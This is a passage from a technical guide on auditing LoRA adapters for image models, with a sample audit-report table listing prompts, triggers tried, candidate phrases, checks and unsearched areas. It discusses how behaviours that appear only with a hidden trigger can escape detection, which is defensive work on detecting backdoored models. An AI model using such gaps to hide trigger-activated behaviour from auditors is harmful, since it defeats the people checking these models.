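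An auditor could run AutoLoRA's search in reverse, scoring a list of phrases against one adapter's vector, much as GSCLIP scores phrases against images. This would suggest candidate descriptions of the change without generating any images. But AutoLoRA's encoder learns from captions of images, so if those images come from ordinary prompts, its training data would include no changes that appear only with a trigger.

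### What an audit report should state

Someone who reads that a model "makes colours more vivid" needs to know what the auditor compared and how. The same is true of a report that found nothing. This example shows the minimum for an imaginary adapter that its publisher describes as "watercolour landscapes":

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The adapter file and its checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the file; loaded alone at scale 1.0 |
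| Base model | SDXL 1.0, as the publisher states; the layer sizes match, but other SDXL versions would fit too |
| Prompts | 600 general captions, 100 landscape prompts with the published trigger, and 10 prompts from a SCOPE search, all analysed separately |
| Settings | One shared seed per prompt, 30 steps, guidance 7.0, 1,024 pixels, no negative prompt |
| Candidates tested | 60 phrases, 30 from each direction of the comparison; 9 passed after correction for the number of phrases; full list attached |
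| Checks passed | 7 of the 9 held on 300 new prompts; people sorting unlabelled images confirmed 5 of those 7 |
| Not searched | Other scales, combinations with other adapters, prompts in other languages, meaningless triggers, loss of variety |

The base model entry should explain how the auditor identified it. If several bases remain plausible, the report should give the results for each.

The audit report should give the number of prompts, list them or name their source, and state which triggers the auditor tried. It should also present findings from a targeted search separately from general ones. For example, if the adapter produces a real person's face only with a prompt that SCOPE found, "produces this person's face" is misleading unless the report includes that prompt.

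The list of candidate phrases should include those that failed. Nine successful phrases out of 60 are stronger evidence than nine out of 3,700, and readers can see from a rejected phrase such as "company logo" that the auditor considered it. The report should also name the VLM, the embedding model and the method, since a different VLM might have proposed other phrases. If the method averages over prompts, as FineXL does, readers should know that opposite changes may have cancelled out.

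The report should give the result and sample size for every check, including those that failed. "Confirmed by human review" could mean that one person glanced at the pictures, or that several people sorted 100 pairs without knowing which model had made them. In the example, two phrases did not hold on the new prompts and two more failed when people sorted the images, so the report should not present those four phrases as findings.

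If the concern is child sexual abuse material, the auditor should not generate any images. The report should include the result of any screening of the model's weights or internal activity, the screening method's known error rates, and the name of the authorised organisation that received the case.

An auditor who reports a negative result should say which prompts it covers. If the 600 general captions produced no recognisable real person, the 3/n bound limits such images to about 0.5% for prompts of that kind, assuming the reviewers would have recognised the person. Names and codes the auditor never tried belong under "Not searched".
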